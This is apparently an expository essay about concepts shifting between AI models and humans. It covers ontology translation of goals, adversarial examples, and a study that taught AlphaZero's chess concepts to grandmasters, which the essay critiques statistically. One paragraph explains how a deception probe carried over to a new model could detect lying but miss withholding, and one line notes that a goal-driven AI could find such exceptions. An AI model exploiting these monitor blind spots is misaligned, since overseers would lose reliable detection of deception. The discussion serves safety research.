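De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Still, it shows how the predictions for different concepts affect goals. A goal about temperature should translate well, because different parts of a gas still indicate the same temperature in the new theory. An instruction to protect every bird species has several translations, one of which covers about twice as many groups as another by the museum survey's estimate.

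The same problem affects monitors. Suppose engineers train a probe to raise an alarm when a model represents deception, and the next model has separate representations for lying and for withholding the truth. A probe carried over from the old model might detect only lying, and tests on ordinary lies would not reveal the failure.

Agreement on ordinary cases can also break down when something searches for exceptions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes image classifiers that recognise apples as people do until someone adds barely visible noise, after which they label the apples as toasters with high confidence. Researchers reduced the problem by training classifiers on each image at several resolutions. The changes that still fooled those classifiers made sense to people, such as making an elephant green and spiky so it looked like a dinosaur. In this case, shared data were not enough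 to produce a human-like concept, but a better design helped. An AI pursuing a goal hard could find such exceptions even if no one intended it to.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People could avoid some of these problems by learning the system's new concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

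"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's representation that separates the line of play it chose from lines it rejected. The study kept only candidates that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, a test that eliminated 97.6% of them. It then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

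Each grandmaster first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

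Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king. This prepares a sacrifice of the queen for a knight and a bishop, which gains no immediate advantage but leaves White better placed. Human players know both provocation and sacrifice, but the combination was unusual. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but after the lesson rejected a similar idea because it left the opponent a pawn ahead.

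The evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues' statistics suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, in whole puzzles, for a net gain of 11, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think experts are less susceptible to it. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program more directly than chess strength. Because the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn, the study can't show what fraction of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

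It does make it likely that people can acquire at least some unfamiliar concepts from a machine without having words for them. Solving new puzzles is also a reasonable test of understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which a person predicts whether a machine's concept applies to new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would set a stricter test, in which scientists taught by an AI must solve problems or design experiments they could not before.

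Words may be a less reliable way to convey such concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary, trained each to stand for a concept such as a one-sentence answer, and asked the model to explain them. Some of its explanations consistently produced the right behaviour when the researchers gave them back to the model, but they looked odd or irrelevant to people, so anyone judging them by how sensible they sounded would have rejected them.
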